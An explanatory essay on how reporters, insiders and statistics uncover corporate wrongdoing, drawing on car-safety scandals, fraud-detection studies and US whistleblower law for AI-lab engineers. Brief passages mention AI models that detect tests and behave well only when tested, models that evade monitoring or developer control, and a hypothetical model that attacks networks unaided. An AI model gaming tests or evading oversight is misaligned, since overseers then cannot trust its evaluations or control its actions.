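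Belt (2025), in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause*, still argues that the finding of pedal confusion is wrong. But cars that manufacturers had fitted with a shift-lock, which keeps the car in Park until the driver presses the brake, drew fewer complaints. That fits pedal error well, because a shift-lock doesn't repair an engine or a brake. According to the National Academies, NHTSA still sorts complaints by criteria derived from the 1989 study.

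One interviewee was a mother whose Audi had killed her young son. CBS could have checked the police report, which recorded that her foot had slipped from the brake to the accelerator. It could also have asked a mechanic not involved in the lawsuits to inspect the brakes of the cars it featured. CBS never retracted the report and called the government's study "an opinion". Audi's American sales fell from about 74,000 cars in 1985 to about 12,000 in 1991. Drivers of other makes were having the same accidents but learned little about how to avoid them.

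### Dateline NBC and the General Motors trucks, 1992

Dateline NBC had a much stronger case than 60 Minutes but spoiled it with about one minute of film. Its 15-minute report of 17 November 1992 concerned full-size General Motors (GM) pickup trucks built from 1973 to 1987, which had fuel tanks on the sides, outside the frame. Most of the report dealt with lawsuits and the testimony of an expert who had previously appeared for GM. Goodale, in *Communications and Media Law*, found that part very convincing.

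The remaining minute showed a car hitting a truck, which caught fire. NBC had hired a firm, the Institute for Safety Analysis, to stage the crash, and the testers had put toy rocket engines under the truck to ignite any leaking fuel. GM went to court for the firm's data. *GM Sues Company That Performed Crash Tests* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reported that the firm's lawyers said its head had been working as a "news-gatherer" and could keep the data private. GM's investigators tracked down the wrecked trucks anyway. General Motors (1993) presented its evidence at a press conference of about two hours on 8 February 1993 and sued NBC the same day.

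NBC apologised on air the next evening, with lawyers still negotiating the wording five minutes before the broadcast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NBC Admits It Rigged Crash, Settles GM Suit*. NBC staff had known about the devices beforehand. The Holmes Report's *GM fights back against explosive media coverage* (1993) reports that they did not tell viewers because the consultants, who had run the test themselves, assured them that the devices had not started the fire.

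An honest test would have supported the story. NHTSA's *General Motors Pickup Truck Defect Investigation; Public Proceeding Scheduled* (1994) describes side-impact tests in which the fuel tanks on GM's trucks leaked and those on comparable Ford trucks did not. Relative to the number of trucks on the road, deaths in side-impact crashes with fire were 2.8 times as frequent in GM's trucks as in Ford's. The added danger was modest, at roughly five extra deaths a year, but the Transportation Secretary made an initial decision that the trucks were defective.

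NBC paid GM $2 million, and the president of NBC News resigned. A survey described in Pew Research Center's *NBC's Believability Burned* (1993) found that the public trusted NBC News less afterwards. GM settled with the government in December 1994 by paying for safety programmes and never recalled the trucks. Nobody can say whether a sound broadcast would have changed that outcome, but the rigged one let GM focus on NBC's use of rockets rather than the trucks' fuel tanks.

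### Faults that reporters missed

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls up only during the test. Car journalists took the results at face value, and one magazine named a Volkswagen diesel its Green Car of the Year. In 2013 a small team from West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid for the work, hoping to show that diesels could be clean. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another up to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

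The team published its results in May 2014, and the press took little notice. California's regulators kept asking Volkswagen to explain the numbers until the company confessed in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. A newsroom could have paid for the road tests, which cost less than many television investigations, but no insider had given reporters a reason to suspect the official figures.

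In 2005, newspaper reviewers, one of them in the New York Times, wrote that a driver's knee could knock the key in the Chevrolet Cobalt, a small GM car, and shut off the engine. The ignition switch was faulty. GM replied that drivers could still control the car. The reviewers treated the fault as an annoyance. They did not know that turning the key also disabled the airbags, just when a crash had become more likely. It would have been useful to ask what else switched off with the engine.

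Lance Cooper, the lawyer for the parents of Brooke Melton, who died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, eventually traced the fault with the help of an engineer, Mark Hood. Hood bought a new replacement ignition switch for about $30 and took it apart beside the one from Melton's car. The new switch had the same part number, but its plunger was longer and it took more force to turn. GM had quietly changed the part, so somebody there had known that the old one was too weak. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

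Theranos cooperated closely with reporters, which contributed to their errors. In June 2014 Fortune put Elizabeth Holmes on its cover, with an article by Roger Parloff that wrongly said Theranos did not buy testing machines from other companies. Theranos gave the article to investors. In December 2015 Parloff published a long correction, blaming Holmes for misleading him and himself for not pressing her on opaque answers. The New Yorker's profile of December 2014 called her account of the technology "comically vague" but was still admiring. Both magazines relied heavily on Holmes and on eminent board members who knew little about blood tests. A search for published data would have raised doubts. In February 2015 the medical researcher John Ioannidis pointed out that Theranos had almost none in the scientific literature.

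### The letter to OpenAI's board, 2023

A claim about an unreleased AI model is harder to check than any of these. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that staff researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. The story linked the warning to a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters described the letter as one of several grievances behind the dismissal, but said it had not seen the letter and the staff who wrote it had not responded.

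The Verge, a technology news site, reported the same day that, according to its source, the board had never received such a letter and research progress had played no part in the dismissal. Reuters's wording also shifted. The story's web address describes the ouster as "precipitated by" the letter, while the headline cited in August 2024 places the warning only "ahead of" the ouster.

Later evidence supports Reuters's account of the Q* project more than its explanation of Altman's dismissal. Altman called the Q* report an "unfortunate leak", and Reuters reported in 2024 that the work had continued under the name Strawberry. OpenAI released o1, a model from that line of research, in September 2024. When the board dismissed Altman, it said he was not "consistently candid". Helen Toner, a director who voted for the dismissal, later described a history of withheld and misrepresented information.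 Ilya Sutskever, who also voted for it, testified in 2025 that he had written a long memo on Altman's honesty. A law firm's review for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI commissioned that review and published only a summary, so it deserves less weight than the directors' own accounts, but none of those accounts relies on a letter about a breakthrough. No copy of the letter appears to have become public.

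Even so, Senator Warren's office (2024) later cited the story in a letter to Altman as evidence that the board had acted partly out of concern about commercialising advances too soon. Reuters could have settled the doubt before publication by seeing the letter it was reporting on, or by getting one director to confirm receiving it. It was more open than NBC about the gaps in its evidence, but readers tend to remember the headline rather than the caveats.

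### Where the errors came from, and which carry over to AI

The three car reports relied on people who were suing the manufacturer or working for those who were, and often on the same people. Mother Jones quoted Byron Bloch, a safety expert, on the Pinto. He also supplied ABC News with Ford's crash-test records, testified for the prosecution when Indiana put Ford on trial, and appeared on Dateline as its expert. The Wall Street Journal's *Manufacturing the Audi Scare* (1989) complained that the Center for Auto Safety sold its research to plaintiffs' lawyers, and the editor of Overlawyered, a blog critical of litigation, made a similar complaint about television's experts in 1993. Both had a point, but reporters cannot simply avoid litigants, because often nobody else outside the company has the documents, as Cooper's work on the ignition switch shows. Reporters can, however, ask an expert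 how a car compares with its rivals. Bloch did not say that the Pinto's bumper was about as bad as those of three rival cars until he was cross-examined in the Indiana trial.

The current lawsuits against AI labs will give reporters useful documents, but also experts paid by one side. Reporters' dependence on the labs may be a bigger problem, because a lab decides who sees a model before release and publishes many of the test scores that reporters repeat. Many of the people who can judge those scores work for the lab or a competitor.

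Stories about AI also use dramatic images, usually a screenshot of a chatbot threatening or deceiving somebody. A genuine reply can still mislead if the tester told the model to play a villain, or tried 200 times and kept the worst answer. Before publishing a screenshot, a reporter needs the whole conversation, any hidden instructions and the number of attempts. If nobody outside the lab can rerun the prompt, a specialist can still examine any logs a source supplies.

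Insiders cannot report a fault they have not noticed. Some Volkswagen engineers knew about the software and kept quiet, but many of the people who investigated the crashes at GM did not know that the switch had changed. AI labs can have the same problem, because nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line and staff may discover a fault only after release. Some models can also detect tests, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use, much as with Volkswagen's diesels. Hood's method would be hard to copy, because outsiders cannot compare a new version of a model with an old one that the lab has withdrawn.

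## Statistical studies: how often the press finds misconduct and what coverage changes

Case histories cannot show how often reporters find a fault, because the cases available for study are mostly the famous ones. Researchers can reduce this selection bias, but not remove it, by studying every case in an official record.

The best records of misconduct cover accounting fraud and breaches of workplace and environmental rules. Nobody could yet do a comparable statistical study of AI labs, because their incident reports are mostly confidential. Anyone estimating how often the press uncovers misconduct at AI labs has to use rates from other industries and consider how well they apply.

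### Who reveals fraud first

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the Journal of Finance in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to establish who first brought each fraud at a large American company to light between 1996 and 2004. They started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits because, they reasoned, lawyers sue almost automatically when bad news hits a big company's share price. They kept American companies with at least $750 million in assets and dropped weak suits, such as those that courts dismissed or that settled for under $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds, nearly all of which ended in settlements without any admission of wrongdoing. For each one, they read about 800 news items to work out who had started the chain of events that exposed it.

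The company's own board or management revealed the fraud in 64 cases, mostly after a change of leadership or a financial crisis. Someone else revealed it in the other 152.

| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers (investors who bet on a falling share price) | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
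| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11.2% | 7.6% |

Dyck, Morse and Zingales's 2007 working paper of the same title gives different percentages: 14% for the media, 19% for employees, 16% for industry regulators, 14% for auditors and 6% for the SEC. The authors later revised these figures, so the two sets should not be mixed.

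The press did about twice as well as the SEC at exposing misconduct, and it did best on the biggest cases. The typical company that the press exposed had assets of $11.4 billion, compared with $4.3 billion for the typical company among all 152. Reporters have a career reason to prefer large companies. Dyck and his coauthors compared 17 journalists who broke these stories with 154 journalists in similar jobs at the same outlets. Within a year, 18 percent of the 17 had been promoted and none had been demoted, while 10 percent of the comparison group had been promoted and 12 percent demoted. The researchers concluded that nobody should rely on the press to monitor smaller companies or "smaller and more technical violations".

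The media's 13.2 percent depends heavily on a coding rule. The researchers credited the media only if the story named no other source for the discovery, not even an anonymous one. Theranos was a private company and so outside the sample, but under this rule employees would have received the credit for Carreyrou's investigation. The figure therefore leaves out much of what people usually mean by investigative journalism. To a lesser extent, the rule can also overstate the media's share, because a reporter may hide a tip so well that the story appears to have no source.

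Gregory Miller, an accounting professor, studied how often the press published an allegation of accounting fraud before the company or the SEC announced anything. He took 263 cases from SEC enforcement releases between 1987 and 2002 and searched an archive of nearly 8,000 publications. The press was first in 75 cases, or 29 percent, according to CJR's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007). In most of those, reporters were passing on an analyst's research or the contents of a lawsuit. Original reporting came first in just over 10 percent of the 263 cases.

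*The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (Miller, 2006) found that share prices fell by 12.6 percent on average when a story contained original findings, and hardly moved when it repeated public information. In one of the original cases, Herb Greenberg, a columnist at the San Francisco Chronicle, rang the number on an advertisement for specialised computer equipment at liquidation prices. The number belonged to a Silicon Valley company that was quietly selling off a line of business while announcing strong results. Few frauds are that easy to check, and the paper found that the press favours cases that interest many readers and cost little to investigate.

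Miller's sample has its own selection problem. The SEC pursues only some frauds, perhaps the most flagrant, and one of its officials said in the early 1990s that about a third of its leads came from the financial press. A newspaper's allegation was more likely to enter the sample if the SEC had read it and acted on it, which would make the press look more successful than it was. False alarms also matter, as the Audi broadcast showed, but Miller did not count them, so the study can't show how often a newspaper that alleges fraud is right.

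### From a share of detected frauds to a chance of detection

The chance that the press will expose a given fraud is much lower than 13.2 percent, because the 152 cases behind that figure exclude frauds that companies revealed themselves and frauds that nobody detected.

With the first group included, the press revealed 20 of all 216 detected frauds, or 9.3 percent. Including the undetected frauds as well requires an estimate of how many there were, which Dyck, Morse and Zingales made in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023).

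They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. Andersen failed after its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed in a huge accounting scandal in late 2001. Andersen's remaining clients had to find new auditors, who had every reason to examine the books closely, and investors and reporters were suspicious of these companies too. Suppose that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud they had already committed. If investigators found three frauds per hundred former Andersen clients and only one per hundred other companies, two out of three frauds at the other companies stayed hidden.

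The actual results were close to that. The study covered misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, among 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. The best estimate is that 33 percent of frauds are detected in normal times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. This estimate is based on two measures, frauds that auditors caught (only 21 cases) and corrections of published accounts (168).

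The assumption that Andersen's clients were ordinary companies holds up fairly well. On eight measures of actual or likely misconduct before the collapse, they looked no worse than other companies, and the gap in detection disappeared in 2004 to 2006. The assumption that scrutiny exposed all of the clients' fraud is surely too strong, but if some stayed hidden, the true detection rate is even lower than 33 percent.

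The rest is multiplication:

chance that the press reveals a given fraud = its share of detected frauds × chance that anyone detects a fraud = 0.093 × 0.33 ≈ 0.03

The 216 detected frauds imply a total of about 650. The press was the first to reveal 20 of these, or roughly one in thirty, although it accounted for more than one in eight of the cases in the table. At the ends of the confidence interval, the total would be 480 or 900, and the share first revealed by the press would be about 4 or 2 percent.

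The press's share of detected frauds can also change when the press does nothing differently. It might rise only because auditors are finding fewer frauds. If everyone else had found half as many, the press's 20 would have made up 17 percent of those detected instead of 9.3, but its chance of finding any particular fraud would still be 3 percent.

Three percent probably understates what reporters contribute, mainly because of the coding rule. If all 26 employees had told their story through a newspaper, which they certainly did not, the press would have revealed 46 of about 650 frauds, or 7 percent. The calculation also leaves out cases where a reporter would have published a month after the auditor resigned, and it averages over large and small frauds, although reporters clearly do better with large ones. Even so, I can find no reasonable adjustment that would bring the figure close to half.

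### What publicity changes

The press can make companies more careful even if it seldom catches anyone, as long as they fear being caught. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, tested this by comparing facilities in places where a newspaper closed with facilities in places where none did. Their data covered 26,450 violations of federal rules, on matters such as workplace safety, pollution and fraud, at 10,647 plants, shops and other facilities of listed American companies from 2000 to 2017.

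In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent. The gap suggests that violations became more serious rather than much more common.

A town in decline might lose both its newspaper and its safety standards, so the authors checked for this. They found the effect mainly at facilities of large or much-covered companies, and mainly in counties with a single newspaper. A general decline should also have affected obscure companies in the same county. The result held when the authors counted only closures they could link to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers.

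The study's main weakness is that it counts only violations that an agency detected and penalised. If local reporters used to tip off inspectors, some violations will have gone unnoticed after the newspaper closed, and the true increase was larger. The data also don't show whether managers had feared that reporters would investigate them or only that they would widely publicise what an inspector had found. Earlier research was mixed. Heese and colleagues cite one study in which critical coverage in the British and American press improved the governance of Russian companies, and another in which coverage of executives' pay changed nothing.

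*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) found that publicity alone can have a large effect. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace-safety regulator, began issuing a press release whenever it fined an employer at least $40,000. It sent the releases to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. Employers fined just above the cutoff were much like those fined just below it, except that only those above it got a press release, so Johnson could compare what happened afterwards at other workplaces near each group.

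According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, compliance at those workplaces improved by 73 percent after a release, and they had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were mostly afraid of how their own workers would react.

These results are of little use for judging investigative reporting, because OSHA had already found the violations and the newspapers only had to print them. The effect is also hard to measure, because researchers see whether a workplace complies only when OSHA inspects it, and a press release may change which workplaces OSHA inspects. Johnson sets out this problem formally in the *Online Appendix*. The American Economic Association noted in an article on the study that the effect may have weakened since, as unions and local newspapers have declined.

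### What insiders do, and what they dare to say

What reporters uncover depends on whether insiders talk, and to whom. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were insiders.

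Half of them first reported to someone inside the organisation, and the other half to someone outside. At least 83 percent made their last report to an outsider. Outsiders could include regulators and lawyers as well as reporters, so the figures do not show how many went to the press. They do fit the pattern at Theranos, where Shultz and Cheung first complained to their superiors.

Between 57 and 67 percent of the 30 suffered retaliation. The figure is a range because some cases were unclear, and with a sample this small, chance could shift either end by more than 15 points. Only four people, or 13 percent, sought anonymity. All four had gone to news organisations or to WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later identified.

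Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only people whose reports had some effect, and that it favours famous cases. Whistleblowers who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous, so the 13 percent figure almost certainly understates how many want anonymity. The sample also leaves out people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet.

Employees who spoke up in the fraud cases suffered similar harm. Dyck and colleagues found that 82 percent of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties substantially changed. Many told reporters, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't". These employees had decided that speaking was worth the risk, so the expected harm to an average employee is probably greater.

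Money seems to offset some of this. Under a federal law, a person who exposes fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. The law often applies in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 percent in others. The study found no sign that the rewards had produced more frivolous lawsuits.

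Contracts also affect what workers disclose. California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws that stop employers from using nondisclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied millions of reviews that workers had posted on Glassdoor, a website for rating employers, and looked for changes in industries where such agreements are common. Average ratings fell by about 6 percent, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent. Reviewers wrote about 8 percent more under "Cons" but no more under "Pros", and they hid less about who they were.

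In the 2022 working paper by Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, ratings fell by about 5 percent and workers filed more complaints with federal agencies, which is closer to whistleblowing than posting an online review. But the laws followed the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment, which encouraged people to speak out regardless of what their contracts said. The comparison between industries accounts for this only if the movement affected them all equally. Nobody checked whether the new complaints were accurate. An early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, offers some support, since workplace safety improved after states limited non-disclosure agreements.

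### How far the findings carry over to AI labs

Reporters like to investigate companies like AI labs because they are famous and a scoop about them can make a career. Both the fraud study and the newspaper study also found the press most effective with large or visible companies. But many of the labs' safety failures are technical and expensive to check. For example, a reporter could not find out that a model had evaded its monitoring through a simple check such as calling the number in an advertisement.

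Labs also lack many of the people who find fraud elsewhere. Analysts, auditors, short sellers, shareholders and the SEC revealed 74 of the 152 frauds in the table, nearly half. They were looking at accounts and share prices, which reveal little about whether a model is safe. Outside researchers do some of this work for AI, but they don't have an auditor's right to inspect a company's records. The press may therefore reveal a larger share of the safety failures that become public, while a larger proportion of failures may never become public, so the 3 percent figure should not be applied to AI labs, even as a rough guess.

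The findings on deterrence apply less well to AI labs, because they depend on rules. Heese and colleagues counted penalties from 44 federal agencies, and the press releases in Johnson's study announced fines. AI labs have few binding safety rules to break, and California did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. A lab can still lose customers or staff over bad publicity, but a manager who reads about a rival's failure has less reason to expect an inspection.

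Johnson's explanation, that employers feared their workers' reaction, may apply less strongly to AI labs than the difficulty of replacing their researchers would suggest. The violations OSHA found endangered the workers themselves, whereas a lab's safety failures mostly endanger other people, so staff may be slower to quit over them.

The findings about insiders probably apply to AI labs in direction but not in size. The median organisation in Beri and Baker's sample had about 38,000 employees. OpenAI and Anthropic are far smaller, and even at Google or Meta only a few people may have seen a given test result, which makes a source easier to identify. Beri and Baker note that AI researchers are a close-knit group and may give up lucrative careers by speaking out. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Exit agreements at some labs have given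 researchers even more to lose. But a well-paid researcher whom several companies want to hire can afford to lose a job more easily than Cheung could at Theranos.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, but a reward like this would do little to change that calculation where no rule provides for a large penalty. The state laws on nondisclosure agreements have a similar gap, because they free workers to talk only about unlawful conduct in the workplace. They may not cover an engineer who saw a lab skip a promised safety test, since skipping it may not have been unlawful.

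## What the law protects when an insider talks, and whether it should cover the press

In American law, an insider's protection depends on what they report and to whom. Suppose an engineer at a large AI lab in California tests a new model and finds that it can break into a well-defended computer network without human help, and that the lab's safeguards don't stop it. The lab releases the model anyway and publishes a summary saying the safeguards blocked every attack. The engineer has kept the test report and could show it to a manager, a government agency, an outside safety group or a reporter.

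Laws against retaliation limit a lab's power to dismiss or demote an engineer who discloses a document. Trade-secret law determines whether the lab can sue over the disclosure and, in extreme cases, whether prosecutors can bring charges. These laws apply separately, so an engineer who is protected from a lawsuit can still lose their job.

### Telling a manager

California's general whistleblower statute, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), protects an employee who tells a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, about a suspected breach of a statute or regulation. The employee can be mistaken but must have reasonable cause to believe there was a breach. The employer also may not retaliate because it suspects that someone is about to report. An employer that retaliates owes the employee up to $10,000 per violation, on top of other remedies.

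Section 1102.5 covers reports of lawbreaking, not of danger alone, and before 2026 the engineer might have struggled to name a law that the lab had broken. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, makes that easier. It forbids a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Developers with revenues above $500 million a year must also follow their own published safety frameworks and may not misstate their compliance. The duty to follow a framework doesn't extend to promises made in a blog post, but a large lab that skips a test promised in its framework breaks state law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

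SB 53 also has its own whistleblower sections, which cover reports of some dangers even if the lab has broken no law. They protect only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The engineer who ran the test almost certainly qualifies, but a colleague in sales who found the report on a shared drive probably doesn't. Section 1102.5 still protects that colleague for reporting that the lab violated SB 53, but the colleague has no protection for reporting a danger alone.

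The danger also has to be very large. It must be a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
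- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A model that helps human criminals plan a cyberattack does not meet the second condition, however much damage results, because the criminals are directing it. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, written before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagined a case much like the engineer's. Evaluators find that users can talk a model into cyberattacks costing tens of millions of dollars, and the company misrepresents the results. Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee who reported this to the government would have any legal recourse. The employee might still have none under SB 53, because the damage is far below $1 billion. The company's false statement would break SB 53 only if it concerned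 catastrophic risk or compliance with the safety framework.

Because the model attacks networks by itself, the engineer in the example has a better case, but would have to argue about how much damage such an attack could do. The engineer would be safer reporting the false summary as well as the danger.

SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for internal reports and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Developers must also share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any director whom a report accuses. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits it with protecting internal reports and making employers post notices of employees' rights.

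An employee with SB 53's protection also has a better chance in court. The employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The lab must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence. The judge need not lift the order if the lab appeals.

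### Telling a government agency

Section 1102.5 covers reports to any government or law enforcement agency. SB 53's protection for reports of danger is narrower, because it names only the state attorney general and "a federal authority". The list omits the EU's AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services, although the California office collects the labs' incident reports and accepts reports from the public. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law to an office not on the list may therefore be unprotected.

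Sharing the test report is a bigger problem than it was with the manager, because the engineer is now taking it out of the company. Section 1102.5 does not protect employees from action by their employer for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets, so a lab could argue that it dismissed the engineer for copying a secret document rather than for contacting the authorities. SB 53's whistleblower sections contain no such exception, and they forbid contracts that prevent the disclosures they protect.

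The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which added an immunity to Title 18 of the federal code, also gives the engineer some protection from a lawsuit. Employees and contractors are not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in court documents filed under seal.

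But the immunity covers only liability, so it doesn't stop an employer from firing the engineer. It also requires the engineer to suspect a violation of law, so a test result that is frightening but lawful doesn't qualify. And it doesn't excuse breaking into files the engineer had no right to open.

Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a March 2018 ruling in a discrimination suit that a dismissed manager brought against her former employer. The employer countered that she had improperly disclosed trade secrets to her attorney. The court found that the Act's immunity covered the disclosure, which she had made under a court order. An engineer who is unsure which agency to approach can therefore ask a lawyer first, and can show the lawyer the report if the purpose is to report a suspected violation.

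SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, applies if the lab's false summary could have misled investors. It forbids anyone from impeding a person's direct communication with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too, and in 2023 the SEC fined one, Monolith Resources, over its separation agreements. The rule doesn't give the engineer a right to sue for reinstatement, and it covers only communication with the SEC.

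The public may learn little from a report to an agency. SB 53 exempts both employees' reports and labs' incident reports from California's Public Records Act. Starting on 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of the employees' reports each year, so a reporter might learn that somebody complained but not which lab the complaint was about.

### Telling an outside safety group

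An independent group of AI researchers might understand the test report better than any official, and could perhaps repeat the test on the released model. None of the American laws described so far protects the engineer for sending them the report. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect disclosures to managers, certain colleagues and public authorities. The trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to officials and attorneys, and Rule 21F-17 covers communication with the SEC.

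The engineer can get some protection by approaching a group's lawyers instead of its researchers. Whistleblower Aid, which helped Frances Haugen with her complaints about Facebook, gives legal help. The trade-secret immunity can cover a confidential disclosure to an attorney, who can then take the matter to an agency. But the engineer gets no protection if a technical expert at the group reads the report and publishes an analysis.

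Sometimes a lab invites a safety group in, and staff may then share what the arrangement allows. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside group. Nolan concluded from what was known at the time that the researchers would probably not qualify for whistleblower protection.

### Telling a reporter

The leading American case on employees who talk to reporters also began with staff whose job was to test a company's systems. Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann joined Boeing in January 2007 as auditors of its computer controls, the procedures that keep financial data accurate. They came to believe that managers were pressing auditors to rate the controls as effective and that outside contractors had too much authority over the audits. Both complained to managers repeatedly.

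In April Andrea James, a reporter at the Seattle Post-Intelligencer, left messages on Tides's and Neumann's work phones. Neither replied at first, because they hoped to settle the matter inside the company. In late May James and a colleague went to Neumann's house, and Neumann agreed to talk. Tides contacted her in July, after a bad performance review he thought was unfair, and forwarded emails and internal documents from his Boeing computer. The newspaper published its article on 17 July. Boeing, which had already begun to suspect leaks, monitored both men's computers and email. It interviewed them in September, and both admitted talking to James. A review board voted unanimously to dismiss them for releasing company information without permission.

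Tides and Neumann sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron fraud. The Act bars listed companies from punishing employees who report certain kinds of fraud to a federal agency, to Congress or to a supervisor. It also covers employees who "cause information to be provided" to them. The two men argued that talking to a newspaper counts, since officials and members of Congress read newspapers.

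The federal appeals court for the western states, including California, disagreed. In *Tides v. The Boeing Co*, Silverman (2011), writing for a three-judge panel, called the argument a "boundless interpretation" because it would protect disclosures to anyone. Congress had listed the protected recipients and left out the press. The judge added that the Senate committee behind the law had wanted to protect reports to people with the authority to act on them.

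Whistleblower Network News' *Ninth Circuit denies protection for going to the media* (2011) called the ruling a major setback and said that going to the media could "never" be protected under the Act. That is slightly too strong. The National Whistleblowers Center had argued that a different clause, on assisting in legal proceedings, might cover some press disclosures, and Silverman declined to consider this because the plaintiffs had not raised it. An engineer who relied on an untested argument in a footnote would still be taking a large risk.

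In the same ruling, Silverman contrasted the two auditors with federal employees. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers only government staff, protects "any disclosure" of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, unless a law specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order keeps the information secret for reasons of defence or foreign policy. Courts have read this to include disclosures to reporters. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the government was about to take marshals off certain overnight flights despite a warning of hijackings. The government dismissed him, and in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) the Supreme Court ruled in his favour. A federal scientist who tested the same AI model and talked to a newspaper could therefore have a legal defence that the lab's engineer lacks.

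The First Amendment restrains the government, so it doesn't protect employees from retaliation by a private lab. Federal labour law lets most employees discuss their own pay and working conditions with the press, but a model's danger to the public is not usually a working condition.

Trade-secret law adds to the risk because a lab could sue the engineer for giving a reporter the test report, and the immunity would not apply. A criminal case would be harder to bring. Under Title 18, theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must show that the person intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. An engineer who only wants to warn the public has a good defense, though establishing it might take an expensive legal fight.

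Talking to a reporter can also weaken the protection for an earlier report to an agency. If the engineer writes to the attorney general in March and gives the document to a newspaper in April, the lab can claim that it dismissed the engineer only for the leak. SB 53 requires the lab to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, but an email to a reporter may be enough. Tides and Neumann lost even though they had complained through proper channels for months before they talked to James.

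The table shows what each law covers when the engineer reports to each of the four recipients.

| Law | Manager | Government agency | Outside safety group | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Code 1102.5 | Breaches of law | Breaches of law, with an exception for trade secrets | No | No |
| SB 53 (staff who handle catastrophic risks) | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | The same, if the recipient is the attorney general or a federal authority | No | No |
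| Defend Trade Secrets Act immunity | Seldom needed | Suspected breaches of law, in confidence | No, except through an attorney | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | No | Possible securities violations, to the SEC only | No | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley (listed companies) | Fraud and breaches of SEC rules | The same, to federal agencies or Congress | No | No, under *Tides* |

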